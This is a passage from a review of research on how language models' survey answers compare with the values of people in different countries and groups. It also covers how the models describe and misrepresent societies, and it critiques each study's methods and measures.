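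These figures already compare Chinese respondents with models' answers in Chinese, so the language of the questionnaire does not explain the gap. In a separate analysis of the WVS items, matching the language to the respondent raised similarity by about 0.04, and so did matching the assigned nationality.

Five models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5) refused certain WVS items, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. The measure needs an answer to every item, so Haslett and colleagues removed these models, and the figures of −0.30 and 0.03 come from the other fifteen. When they assigned the models a nationality, more of them answered, and only DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B had to be removed. The pattern was the same, so the refusals probably did not create it. But the removed models were the ones most reluctant to judge contested questions, and someone who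 finds the answer obvious may see that reluctance as taking sides.

Haslett and colleagues also removed items to see which ones caused the gap. On the WVS, the models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. On the MFQ-2, the care items mattered most, and removing them closed about a third of the gap. Haslett and colleagues suggest that possible reasons include developers' emphasis on harmlessness during alignment training, the dominance of English online, and the use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. They could not test these explanations because the companies keep their training data secret.

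On the MFQ-2, the Chinese participants' average answers were themselves slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so any set of answers might look somewhat American on this questionnaire. Haslett and colleagues found that the lean toward Americans was much larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average, so the result still holds in a weaker form.

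The larger limitation is that only two countries were compared. A model that is closer to Americans than to Chinese people might be even closer to the Dutch or the Canadians. Studies with more countries are needed to tell whether the lean is American, Western or something else.

### Which country comes closest

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared eight models with six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. They used Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which grew out of a survey of employees at a large international company. Its 24 questions produce scores on six dimensions, such as individualism, or acceptance of unequal power. The individualism score, for example, is

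35(m₄ − m₁) + 35(m₉ − m₆) + C,

where m₄ is the average answer to question 4 on a five-point scale, and C is a constant that puts the midpoint at 50. Luther and Brown gave each model the survey 50 times without naming a country. They then added up the absolute differences between its six scores and each country's:

| Model | Closest country | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | United States | 52.1 |
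| Llama 3.1 | Iran | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | United States | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 107.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114.2 |
| Mistral Large | none close | over 200 on average |

Five of the eight models were closest to the United States, and the two DeepSeek models were further from China than from any other country. This agrees with what Haslett and colleagues found. But Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, both from American companies, were closest to Iran, followed by India and France. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used Hofstede's dimensions, similarly found that GPT-4 had difficulty with American culture and adapted best to Chinese settings.

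These results are weak evidence that GPT-4 has Iranian values. The formulas multiply differences between answers by 25 to 40, so changing one answer by one step can move a score by up to 40 points, which is most of DeepSeek V3.1's distance from the United States. A model that gave the same answer to every question would score 50 on all six dimensions, and would then come closest to the country whose scores were nearest 50. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also warns that Hofstede's published country scores include constants that he did not report, so absolute scores are not comparable. Different constants could change which country is closest to a model.

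That study combined Hofstede's questions with 39 from the WVS and put them to ten models in 11 languages. It measured correlations, which don't depend on the constants. The models' answers leaned towards those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Models from American, European and Chinese companies gave very similar answers, which were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance.

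Liu, Kaneko and Chu had the widest coverage, with 144 WVS questions and 66 countries and regions. They asked each model to estimate the percentage of answers each option would get. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 aligned most closely with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), while Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) were among the countries it aligned with least. Slovakia and Mongolia also scored surprisingly high, which is hard to explain by an abundance of Slovak and Mongolian training text.

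A model may match a country well only because that country's opinions are close to the world average. Liu, Kaneko and Chu therefore calculated how well the average human distribution matches each country and used that as a baseline. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the baseline for the United States, better for some other rich countries, and worse for most countries, including Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia.

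These results are consistent with each other if models give moderate answers on most subjects and liberal ones on sex and family life. Such answers look American when China is the only other country compared, but as much north-west European as American when the Netherlands and Germany are included. On Hofstede's questions, many of which concern work, models can resemble almost any country.

### Language and the amount of text online

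*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether a model prompted in Danish, for example, answers with Danish assumptions. It covered English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and used three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's. Without naming a country, the researchers asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down their replies, rather than give its own opinion. GPT-3.5 then labelled each imagined reply as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour on each topic with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

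A model counted as US-centric in a language if its replies in that language matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where people speak it natively. Five of the six models were US-centric in Dutch and three in Danish, but none were in Portuguese. This may be because Dutch and Danish are each spoken mainly in one small country, while Brazil and Portugal together produce much more text. All six models were US-centric in English, meaning their replies matched American opinion better than the opinion of English speakers in general.

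Models with better language skills didn't reliably match local opinion better. Among the Gemma models, those that scored higher on language tests were a closer match in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the higher-scoring models tended to match less well. Rystrøm and colleagues added a third family of models, OLMo, in the published version, and its results were also inconsistent. Even the best matches were weak, with correlations of around 0.4.

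Studies disagree on whether translating survey questions brings models' answers closer to those of people who speak the language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. Translating the questions changed the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but barely changed their distance from those of people who had answered in that language. The distance shrank by 0.01 for Gemini and grew slightly for the other three. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that asking in Chinese raised average alignment with China from 0.812 to 0.837, and asking in German raised alignment with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. The results might differ because their models stated whole distributions, while those in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues gave single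 answers, which cannot match a divided population in any language.

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether the amount of text available in a language could explain how accurately models report national values in that language. They asked GPT-4o to answer 94 WVS questions as a citizen of a given country, in a language spoken there, for 21 country-language pairs such as Kenya and Swahili. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the national average by at least 50% of that average. The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least online text as for those with the most. The number of websites in a language, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4-turbo, an earlier model.

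The definition of an error inflates some of these differences because it measures the model's miss as a percentage of the country's average. If a country's average is 4 out of 10 and the model answers 6, the difference is 50% and counts as an error. If the survey had numbered the same scale in the opposite direction, the figures would be 7 and 5, and the difference of 29% would not count. The same miss is therefore more likely to count as an error in countries whose people choose low numbers. On the WVS items about ethics, 1 means "never justifiable", so a society that condemns most of the actions will have low averages, and small misses will count as errors. Ethical values were one of the three subjects on which the low-resource languages did markedly worse, along with security and politics.

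The correlation also has several possible causes. Kazemi and colleagues point out that Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, which were among the countries with the largest deviations, all restrict political freedom. What people there write online may differ from what they tell an interviewer, so more text would not necessarily help. The researchers also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate despite its sizeable presence online. Including it would probably have weakened the correlation. The 44% suggests that languages with little online text tend to get worse results, but it does not measure the share of the errors that missing text causes.

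### Models released in 2026

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with survey results from 40 countries. It placed the models and countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces ten WVS indicators to two dimensions. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Distances on the map are measured in a straight line, and the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre.

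When the researchers asked about "a population of adults" without naming a country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. Guessing the centre of the map every time would have produced a smaller error, so the models' default answers lean in some direction. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models evidently have fairly accurate information about most countries that their default answers do not reflect.

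Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, while the fourth, Gemini, showed no bias on that dimension. Across the models, the error was smallest for Iran (0.09) and largest for Thailand (0.40). Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors. Japanese and Korean have far more text online than many of the languages that Kazemi and colleagues studied, so a shortage of text can't fully explain these models' errors.

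The models' answers about a country were also out of date. When the question gave no year, the answers best matched a survey that was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one, which was itself several years old. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the typical change. Daryani and colleagues warn that treating a society as unchanging encourages people to see its traits as fixed, a representational harm known as reifying a group.

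*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen, 2026) compared a dozen models with 88 countries and again found the models clustered near Western, English-speaking countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a model as far as the distance between real countries, which makes exact positions hard to trust.

### Groups within a country

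National averages can't show whether a model is further from some of a country's people than from others. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They put 47 of its questions on values and opinions, in English, to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. For each person and question, the score was

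1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

and they averaged it over the questions.

Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group in the study, 0.035 below the average for all respondents, which puts them about a third of a point further from the model on a ten-point question. Eastern Orthodox Christians also scored low, while Protestants scored 0.051 higher than the lowest religious groups. Religious people were further from the models than non-religious people. People with less education, people who struggled on their household income, and people who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority were also further away. However, people living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in any other type of place, which does not fit the idea that models are tuned to the urban elite.

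Religion, income and country overlap, and the figures for each group do not separate their effects. For example, many Orthodox respondents live in the Balkans, where scores were low across the whole population. The gap between Sweden (highest) and Bulgaria (lowest) was 0.09, larger than the gap between any two groups on a single social characteristic. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have the same social mix, the differences between countries hardly shrank. They suspect that much of the religious gap comes from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, which would match the questions behind the Chinese–American gap.

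The scoring formula and the models' refusals both limit comparisons between models. The formula rewards answers in the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.75, and one that always answered 1 would score 0.55. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the two that tended to choose the midpoint. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer about 21% of the time, compared with 1% for DeepSeek V4. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. These may be some of the questions on which religious and secular people differ most.

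The evidence on older people is inconsistent. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models 1,489 questions from Pew's American surveys. The models reflected the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent worshippers least well. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) cites this result alongside a cross-national study in which models simulated older Americans better than younger ones, and another in which Generation Z was among the groups models most often misportrayed. Differences in the task may explain part of the conflict, since a model's default opinions can be far from those of older people even if it predicts their answers well when asked to. Among the ten models in the European study, the youngest and oldest generations both scored below average, but the pattern varied so much between models that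 the average means little.

Religion is the more consistent source of disagreement. *Value systems of artificial intelligence and university students* reports that models ranked theoretical values (roughly, the pursuit of knowledge) first, while the students ranked religious values first. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) divided Singapore's WVS respondents into demographic groups and found that the groups differed most on religious values and least on trust and social ties. A model that exactly matched Singapore's national average would therefore misrepresent many Singaporeans, especially on religion.

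## What survey answers can and cannot show about a model's values

An interviewer who asks someone about divorce can usually assume that the person already had an opinion, would give much the same answer if the options came in a different order, and acts on that opinion to some extent. Researchers can't assume this of a language model, so they have tested whether its answers stay the same when the format changes and whether they predict what it does in a particular case. They have also questioned the human data used for comparison, which often reduce millions of people to a single national average.

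### Wording, order and format

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how the format of a survey question affects a model's answers. It put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, for which it had answers from 15 countries, to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It varied only the presentation, listing the options from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way round, and requiring the model to reply with either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so reversing the options could make the same model resemble a different country.

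Khan and colleagues also tested preferences the models had not stated outright. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Asking the models for two or three sentences of reasoning with each rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term letters by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the preference about unequal power by only 0.015. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also had large effects on some dimensions and no detectable effect on others. Changing the number of points on the rating scale mattered much less.

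Whether a model shows a preference can depend on whether the survey offers a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes and reported in 2025 that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or from another, for every pairing of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, its answers ranked the countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the middle every time. Both results can be right, because a model can treat the countries as tied and still favor some of them when it has to choose. A hospital that used a model to allocate scarce treatment would need to know how the model breaks ties.

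The order of the answer options also affects newer models' survey results. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinionated text and measured how the mixture changed their agreement scores. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of the change. The same training could therefore seem to push a model towards an opinion or away from it, depending on which order was used.

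People's survey answers also shift with the framing and order of questions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges this but argues that changes that preserve a question's meaning should not drastically alter the answer. Researchers can average over many formats and report the spread. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* recommends letting the model reason first, sampling dozens of answers and using several measures of similarity, because the choice of method can make a model look more or less like a population than it is. Averaging gives a more stable result, but it can't show that the model has an underlying opinion.

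Random format effects also can't easily explain why all the models that Haslett and colleagues could compare came out closer to Americans than to Chinese people, because random shifts would have sent some models the other way. A bias shared by all the models could still produce this pattern. The researchers standardised each model's ratings, which removes a general preference for high numbers, for example. Standardising would not remove a bias that affected only some items, and the researchers did not check for one by changing the order of the scale.

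Researchers can also give a model many choices between pairs of outcomes and fit a single set of preferences to its answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that these preferences stay coherent when researchers translate the questions into seven languages, reword them, relabel the options or add unrelated text. The paper's main argument, however, is that the setting in which a company deploys a model reshapes these preferences, so a model whose preferences are stable under rewording may still show different ones in use.

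Khan and colleagues accept that results from surveys of models may hold in narrow circumstances. They recommend that researchers register their tests in advance and try to disprove their own findings.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Even a stable answer may be a poor guide to what a model does. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 values, including loyalty and social power, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria. For every value in every setting, a language model wrote two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. The seven models first rated their agreement with each value and then, in a separate task, chose between the two actions.

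The models' stated values often conflicted with the actions they chose. When asked about work in India, one model rejected social power as a value but chose an action in which a manager makes the team's decisions, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Shen and colleagues measured consistency with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowest, at 0.18. Several models were less consistent in African and Asian settings than in North American and European ones. Llama 3.3, for example, scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda.

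These scores make the gap look larger than it is. The formula is

F1 = 2d / (2d + m),

where d is the number of values that the model rejected in both tasks and m is the number of mismatches. Values that it accepted in both tasks don't count. Suppose a model accepts 80 values in both tasks, rejects 4 in both and gives mismatched answers on 16. Its answers match 84% of the time, but its F1 is 8/24, or 0.33. In the actual data, the two answers conflicted in only 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. That is still a real gap. The models accepted 70% to 80% of the values, so two unrelated sets of answers would already match roughly 58% to 68% of the time.

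Some mismatches may come from how the actions were labelled. A manager who delegates and enforces deadlines, for example, could just be doing the job well, and a model can recommend that without favouring power over others. When 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 actions, they judged 88% of them correct. If the other 12% were mislabelled, such errors could explain a good share of the conflicts. One of the researchers also read 7,106 of the conflicts and assigned only 480 to a category of risk, mostly discrimination.

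When stated values and actions conflicted, GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly accepted a value and then chose the action against it. No single correction could therefore predict actions from stated values across models.

Psychologists have found a similar gap in people, for example between their attitudes to recycling and whether they recycle. The gap matters more for models, because users mostly encounter a model's values in what it recommends. Asking a model what to do in a scenario may also be a better measure than a questionnaire. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tried five wordings of each task and found that scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. It also found that American and Chinese models had similar value profiles, which fits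 the survey evidence that a model's country of origin makes little difference.

Asking a model to choose between two prepared actions is still a multiple-choice test. It does not show what the model would suggest unprompted or how it would respond if the user objected. Researchers can establish either only by testing the model in longer conversations.

### General values and particular situations

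Someone who values both family duty and personal freedom may put one first when a parent disapproves of a marriage and the other first when considering a job in another city. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, tested how much a questionnaire reveals about such decisions when people, not models, fill it in. Their dataset, Re³Culture, covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They describe it as including more than 700 people and 6,000 questions about concrete situations, but the detailed counts are 924 people and 6,402 completed responses to 4,219 different questions.

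Local firms recruited people with a long connection to the culture, based on their nationality, residence, language, family background and how they identified themselves. The researchers then aimed for a mix of ages, genders and regions (or, in Singapore, ethnic groups). Everyone had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, so the sample leaves out people who know nothing about them.

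The candidate questions came from logs of real chatbot conversations and from earlier datasets. GPT-5.2 removed questions that facts alone could settle and questions that hardly anyone faces, judging by web searches. Further filters kept questions that models answered differently when playing people from different cultures. Members of each community then rated a question from 1 to 5 on how important it was to their culture's values, how differently other cultures would answer it, and how likely it was to come up in real life. They had to pick another question if they gave it less than 4 on any of these.

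This let members help decide which questions were revealing, but only from a pool that models had already screened. If the models missed a conflict of values in a question, the question could be removed before any member saw it. Failing to recognise a value is one of the faults that such a dataset should help to detect. In all four countries, members most often chose questions about family, education, work and personal life. Singaporeans chose questions about religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the four-country average.

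Participants answered each question twice, once for themselves and once according to what they thought their community expected. Each time, they selected the values that mattered, ranked them and wrote an answer. When asked whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight, a Singaporean participant put modesty first when answering for the community, but put rewarding competence and achievement first when answering personally.

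Participants in a study by Yao and colleagues completed a 21-item questionnaire that measures ten basic values from Schwartz's theory, such as conformity, tradition and self-direction. The researchers took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently in a situation and checked whether the questionnaire put them in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched less often when the questionnaire came from a participant with a very different profile, so a person's own answers gave some information about their decisions, but not much.

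Priorities also changed with the subject, so a single profile can't be right for both of the subjects compared here. On law, rights and social justice, conformity had 0.201 of the total weight across all ten values and self-direction had 0.153. On personal life choices, self-direction had 0.361 and conformity had 0.115.

People can agree for different reasons. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy, while the Chinese participant stressed public safety and social order. A survey that recorded only their agreement would miss this difference. A model could also give the answer they both want but justify it with a value only one of them holds.

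Asking people which chatbot answers they prefer doesn't reliably show which answers match their values. Yao and colleagues reanalysed 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, an earlier international dataset. When explaining their preferences, users mentioned agreement with their values in 11.4% of cases and helpfulness in 55.7%.

The 53% figure probably understates what questionnaires can do. GPT-5.4 assigned each value participants selected to one of Schwartz's ten, and some, such as saving face, don't fit neatly into any. Errors in this step would push the result towards 50%. A measure that barely predicts one decision may still predict the average of many quite well, and most comparisons between models and people concern averages. Still, a developer who trained a model to reproduce a community's questionnaire answers would have little assurance that it could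 handle the community's actual dilemmas.

Collecting answers from hundreds of people is expensive, so researchers sometimes ask models to answer as members of a community. Yao and colleagues tried this with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with models built for Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia, and with models they had trained on cultural datasets. Telling a model which culture or what kind of person to represent brought its questionnaire answers closer to the community's. But the simulated demographic groups differed less from each other than the real groups did.

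The simulations were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. They tended to fit people under 45 better than older people. In Singapore, they fitted the Chinese, Indian and Malay groups better than smaller ones such as Eurasians. Anyone who used these simulations in place of the community would oversimplify it and leave out some of its members.

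The test somewhat disadvantaged the models. The researchers ran the demographic simulations at a low-randomness setting and took one answer per profile, which limits variety. They also judged the simulations against random subsets of the human participants, which were bound to resemble the full sample because they were part of it.

### National averages and the people behind them

In the data Haslett and colleagues used, the average Chinese answers about moral foundations were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This can happen when people within a society disagree, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

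Suppose half the people in society A give centred ratings of 3, −2 and −1 to three items, and the other half give −1, −2 and 3. The average is 1, −2 and 1, which nobody in A gave. Its cosine similarity to each person's ratings in A is 6/√84, or about 0.65. If everyone in society B gives 2, −3 and 1, the cosine similarity of A's average to their ratings is 9/√84, or about 0.98. A model that reproduced A's average exactly would therefore give answers much more similar to those of people in B than to those of people in A.

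The Chinese case is much milder, and it did not occur on the World Values Survey items, where the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals. Haslett and colleagues compared the models with individuals, so their main result does not assume that the average represents a typical person. They warn that the national differences don't reliably predict an individual's values.

Averages may also make models look worse at imitating a country than they are. Khan and colleagues told models to answer as a typical person from each of 15 countries. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from human answers as two countries' human answers were from each other. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model is.

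GlobalOpinionQA records what share of a country's respondents chose each answer, but not which person gave which answers, so the researchers had to reduce each country to a single list of numbers. If those numbers are averages, they lie closer to the middle of the scale, and therefore closer to each other, than most individuals' answers do. A real citizen might therefore also score badly on this test.

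There is still a case for comparing countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that people's answers usually differed more between countries than between groups defined by gender, age, education or income. It reported Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a pair of countries differs more than a pair of the other groups, minus the probability that it differs less. The values ranged from 0.649 for education to 0.846 for gender, which means that, ignoring ties, the countries differed more in about 82% to 92% of comparisons.

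Yao and colleagues found a much smaller gap between cultural and demographic differences. On Schwartz's ten values, cultures differed by 0.354 points on average, and demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306. The four cultures are all Asian and three share a Confucian heritage, so a more varied set would probably have differed more. Averages for small groups are also noisy, which exaggerates the differences between them.

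Neither comparison included religion, which is the most consistent source of disagreement in surveys of groups within countries. Even if country is the best single predictor of a person's values, it may still predict them poorly.

### The claim a survey result supports

A survey result applies only to the topics it covered, so a model whose answers about divorce resemble American ones may not resemble Americans on inequality. Khan and colleagues had models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries into clusters, first using all six cultural dimensions and then using fewer. Clusters based on only a few dimensions matched the full version little better than chance, while those based on most of the dimensions scored above 0.8 on an index of agreement where 1 is a perfect match. Real national data followed the same pattern, so the problem isn't unique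 to models.

Haslett and colleagues therefore found that, on World Values Survey items about whether 19 actions are justifiable, the models' default answers are closer to American than to Chinese opinion. This does not establish that the models have American values in general. Reversing the scale and rewording the items would show how stable these defaults are.

A difference between a model's survey answers and a group's does not establish harm. A model that rates casual sex as more justifiable than most Chinese people do is endorsing a view when asked for one. It may still report Chinese opinion accurately, as the models that Daryani and colleagues tested did for most countries once the question named the country. It may also give a conservative Chinese parent advice that respects the parent's values. To show harm, a critic needs evidence that the model's default view carries over into such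 tasks, for example by replacing the parent's values in the advice, and that someone is worse off as a result.

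## How models describe societies and how members judge the descriptions

People who ask a chatbot about another society usually want a description of it, not the model's own opinions. A model can fail at this by leaving the society out, reducing it to one or two traits, or getting its customs wrong. Researchers have looked for these faults by coding large numbers of descriptions and by asking people from the places described to read them.

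### Regions and cities that models leave out or simplify

The idea that absence from a medium harms a group comes from media studies. The encyclopedia entry *Gender and Media* traces it to George Gerbner and Larry Gross, who wrote in 1976 that "representation in the fictional world signifies social existence; absence means symbolic annihilation." The sociologist Gaye Tuchman applied the idea to women in *The Symbolic Annihilation of Women by the Mass Media* (1978). She argued that Americans learn basic lessons about social life from the mass media, much as illiterate peasants once did from the carvings and stained glass of cathedrals. A later essay, *Gender*, lists absence, trivialization and condemnation as the three ways the media symbolically annihilated women in her account.

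Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to AI by testing models for erasure by omission and by simplification. Neither category covers condemnation, although GPT-3's hostile summary of French secularism was closer to condemnation than to either of them. Researchers who use only these two categories can detect when a model fails to recognise a value but may miss when it overrides one.

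To test for simplification, Qadri and colleagues asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, to describe 50 cities. They used five requests for each city, such as "Tell me about" the city, and collected ten answers to each request, for 2,500 descriptions in total. Eleven paid raters in India marked the themes in the descriptions. Three raters marked each description, and the majority decided. The culture theme included art, architecture, museums and language, and the economy theme included business, growth and poverty.

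The raters found the economic theme in 20.0% of the descriptions of African cities, more than for any other continent. They found the cultural theme in 21.4%, less than for Europe, North America or Latin America. PaLM mentioned culture in African cities slightly more often than the economy, so the imbalance appears only in comparison with other continents. Still, 21.4% is low, because one of the five requests asked specifically about the city's culture, and a model that kept to the subject would have reached 20% from that request alone.

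The rankings of individual cities are less clear. Nine of the ten cities with the lowest scores for culture were African or Asian, as were seven of the ten with the highest scores for economy. Nearly half the cities on the list are in Africa or Asia, so we would expect about five in each group of ten by chance, which is well below nine but not far from seven.

Qadri and colleagues connect the pattern to what the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie calls a "single story", in which Africa is a place of economic problems and potential while Europe has civilisation. But nobody from the 50 cities read the descriptions, and the raters recorded only their topics, not whether they were accurate or respectful. One description calls Lagos the commercial nerve centre of Nigeria, and many people in Lagos might be pleased with that.

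The cultural theme also has little to do with values. Among the printed examples, the clearest judgment of a society's values is a description of Riyadh as beautiful but suffering from "oppressive laws enforced by the religious police". The raters classed it under social issues, so it is not included in the comparison between culture and economy.

Qadri and colleagues tested for omission by asking PaLM 2, the next model in the series, for travel advice. They wrote seven requests such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?", placed them in four settings, including an educational tutor, and collected 280 answers. Eight of 22 world regions never appeared: Central, Eastern and Western Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Melanesia, Micronesia and Polynesia. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers, and Western Europe and Eastern Asia in 41% each.

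Omission affected rich regions too. Every recommendation for Northern Europe was London, so Stockholm and Copenhagen never appeared, and neither did Nairobi. Southern Asia did appear, but mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey, which is a form of simplification.

It is reasonable to recommend Paris to someone who likes museums, and an answer that names one or two cities must leave out nearly everywhere. Whether the omissions amount to erasure depends on what Liu and colleagues call the base knowledge. If travel advice should follow the number of famous museums, the answers about art look defensible, but that standard doesn't explain why the three African regions were also missing from all 40 answers about history and all 40 about spiritual journeys.

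### Stories that Indian readers checked

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, let readers decide what counts as a misrepresentation. They began with 24 people at an academic institution in India, nine in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys. GPT-4 wrote stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in each participant's home region. The participants highlighted whatever seemed wrong and explained why, and the researchers sorted the comments into 18 codes and then into seven categories:

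| Category | Something a reader objected to |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar selling chicken |
| Unlikely scenario | A whole city buzzing with excitement about one wedding |
| Cliché | Filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian household |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" in place of the name of a dish |
| Factual error | A desert at the edge of Jodhpur |
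| Linguistic inaccuracy | The word for an uncle applied to an aunt |
| Logical error | A temple priest called Father Thomas |

Clichés and oversimplifications can be true, so a fact-checker could miss what bothered readers from the communities portrayed. South Indians do drink filter coffee, for example, though one reader pointed out that many prefer tea. Another reader concluded that "the writer is not from India" because the stories relied on things that outsiders associate with the country.

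Bhagat and colleagues then hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote stories of about 1,000 words set in the annotators' home areas, in English and 13 Indian languages. Each annotator read five stories, 540 in total, and marked passages using the seven categories or "other". They marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.4 per story, with at least one in 88% of the stories.

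The 88% covers much more than cultural errors. It includes spelling mistakes and plot holes, and the guidelines told annotators to mark anything that seemed weird or out of place. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common fault in the English stories, but they averaged only 0.8 per story. In the Indian languages, linguistic errors were the most common. Only one person read each story, so we don't know whether another local reader would have agreed. The study also didn't include stories by human authors, who might make similar mistakes when writing about unfamiliar places, such as a Delhi novelist describing a small town in Manipur.

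Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more marked passage than stories set in large cities, and cultural and factual errors increased the most. Smaller places probably have less written about them online. A study that treated India as a single unit would have missed this difference, just as national averages hid differences within countries in the survey research.

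Bhagat and colleagues also describe a trade-off between getting a culture wrong and hardly mentioning it. Llama 3.3 had the fewest marked passages, at 3.5 per story, but also the fewest references to culturally specific things such as dishes, clothes and rituals, at about 46 per story compared with 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They infer that Llama may have avoided mistakes by writing generic stories. A simpler explanation may be that Llama's stories were about half as long as Gemini's, since both models made about 2.1 such references per sentence in their data.

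Annotators rated how well they could relate to each story on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.25. Stories with more passages marked as errors tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.27, so most of the variation in ratings evidently came from something other than the number of errors.

### Whether the models knew better

A model that puts a statue in the wrong place may lack the correct information, or it may have it and still make the mistake. To find out which, Bhagat and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn the marked passages into questions that made sense without the story. One story put the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a hero of Manipur, at the Polo Ground, so the question was where the statue stands. After 61 people had checked and corrected the questions, 1,683 remained.

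When each model was asked questions drawn from its own stories, the six models answered an average of about 76% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. They often had the right information but did not use it in their stories. Daryani and colleagues found a similar pattern with survey data. When a country was named, the answers reflected fairly accurate knowledge that was missing from the default answers.

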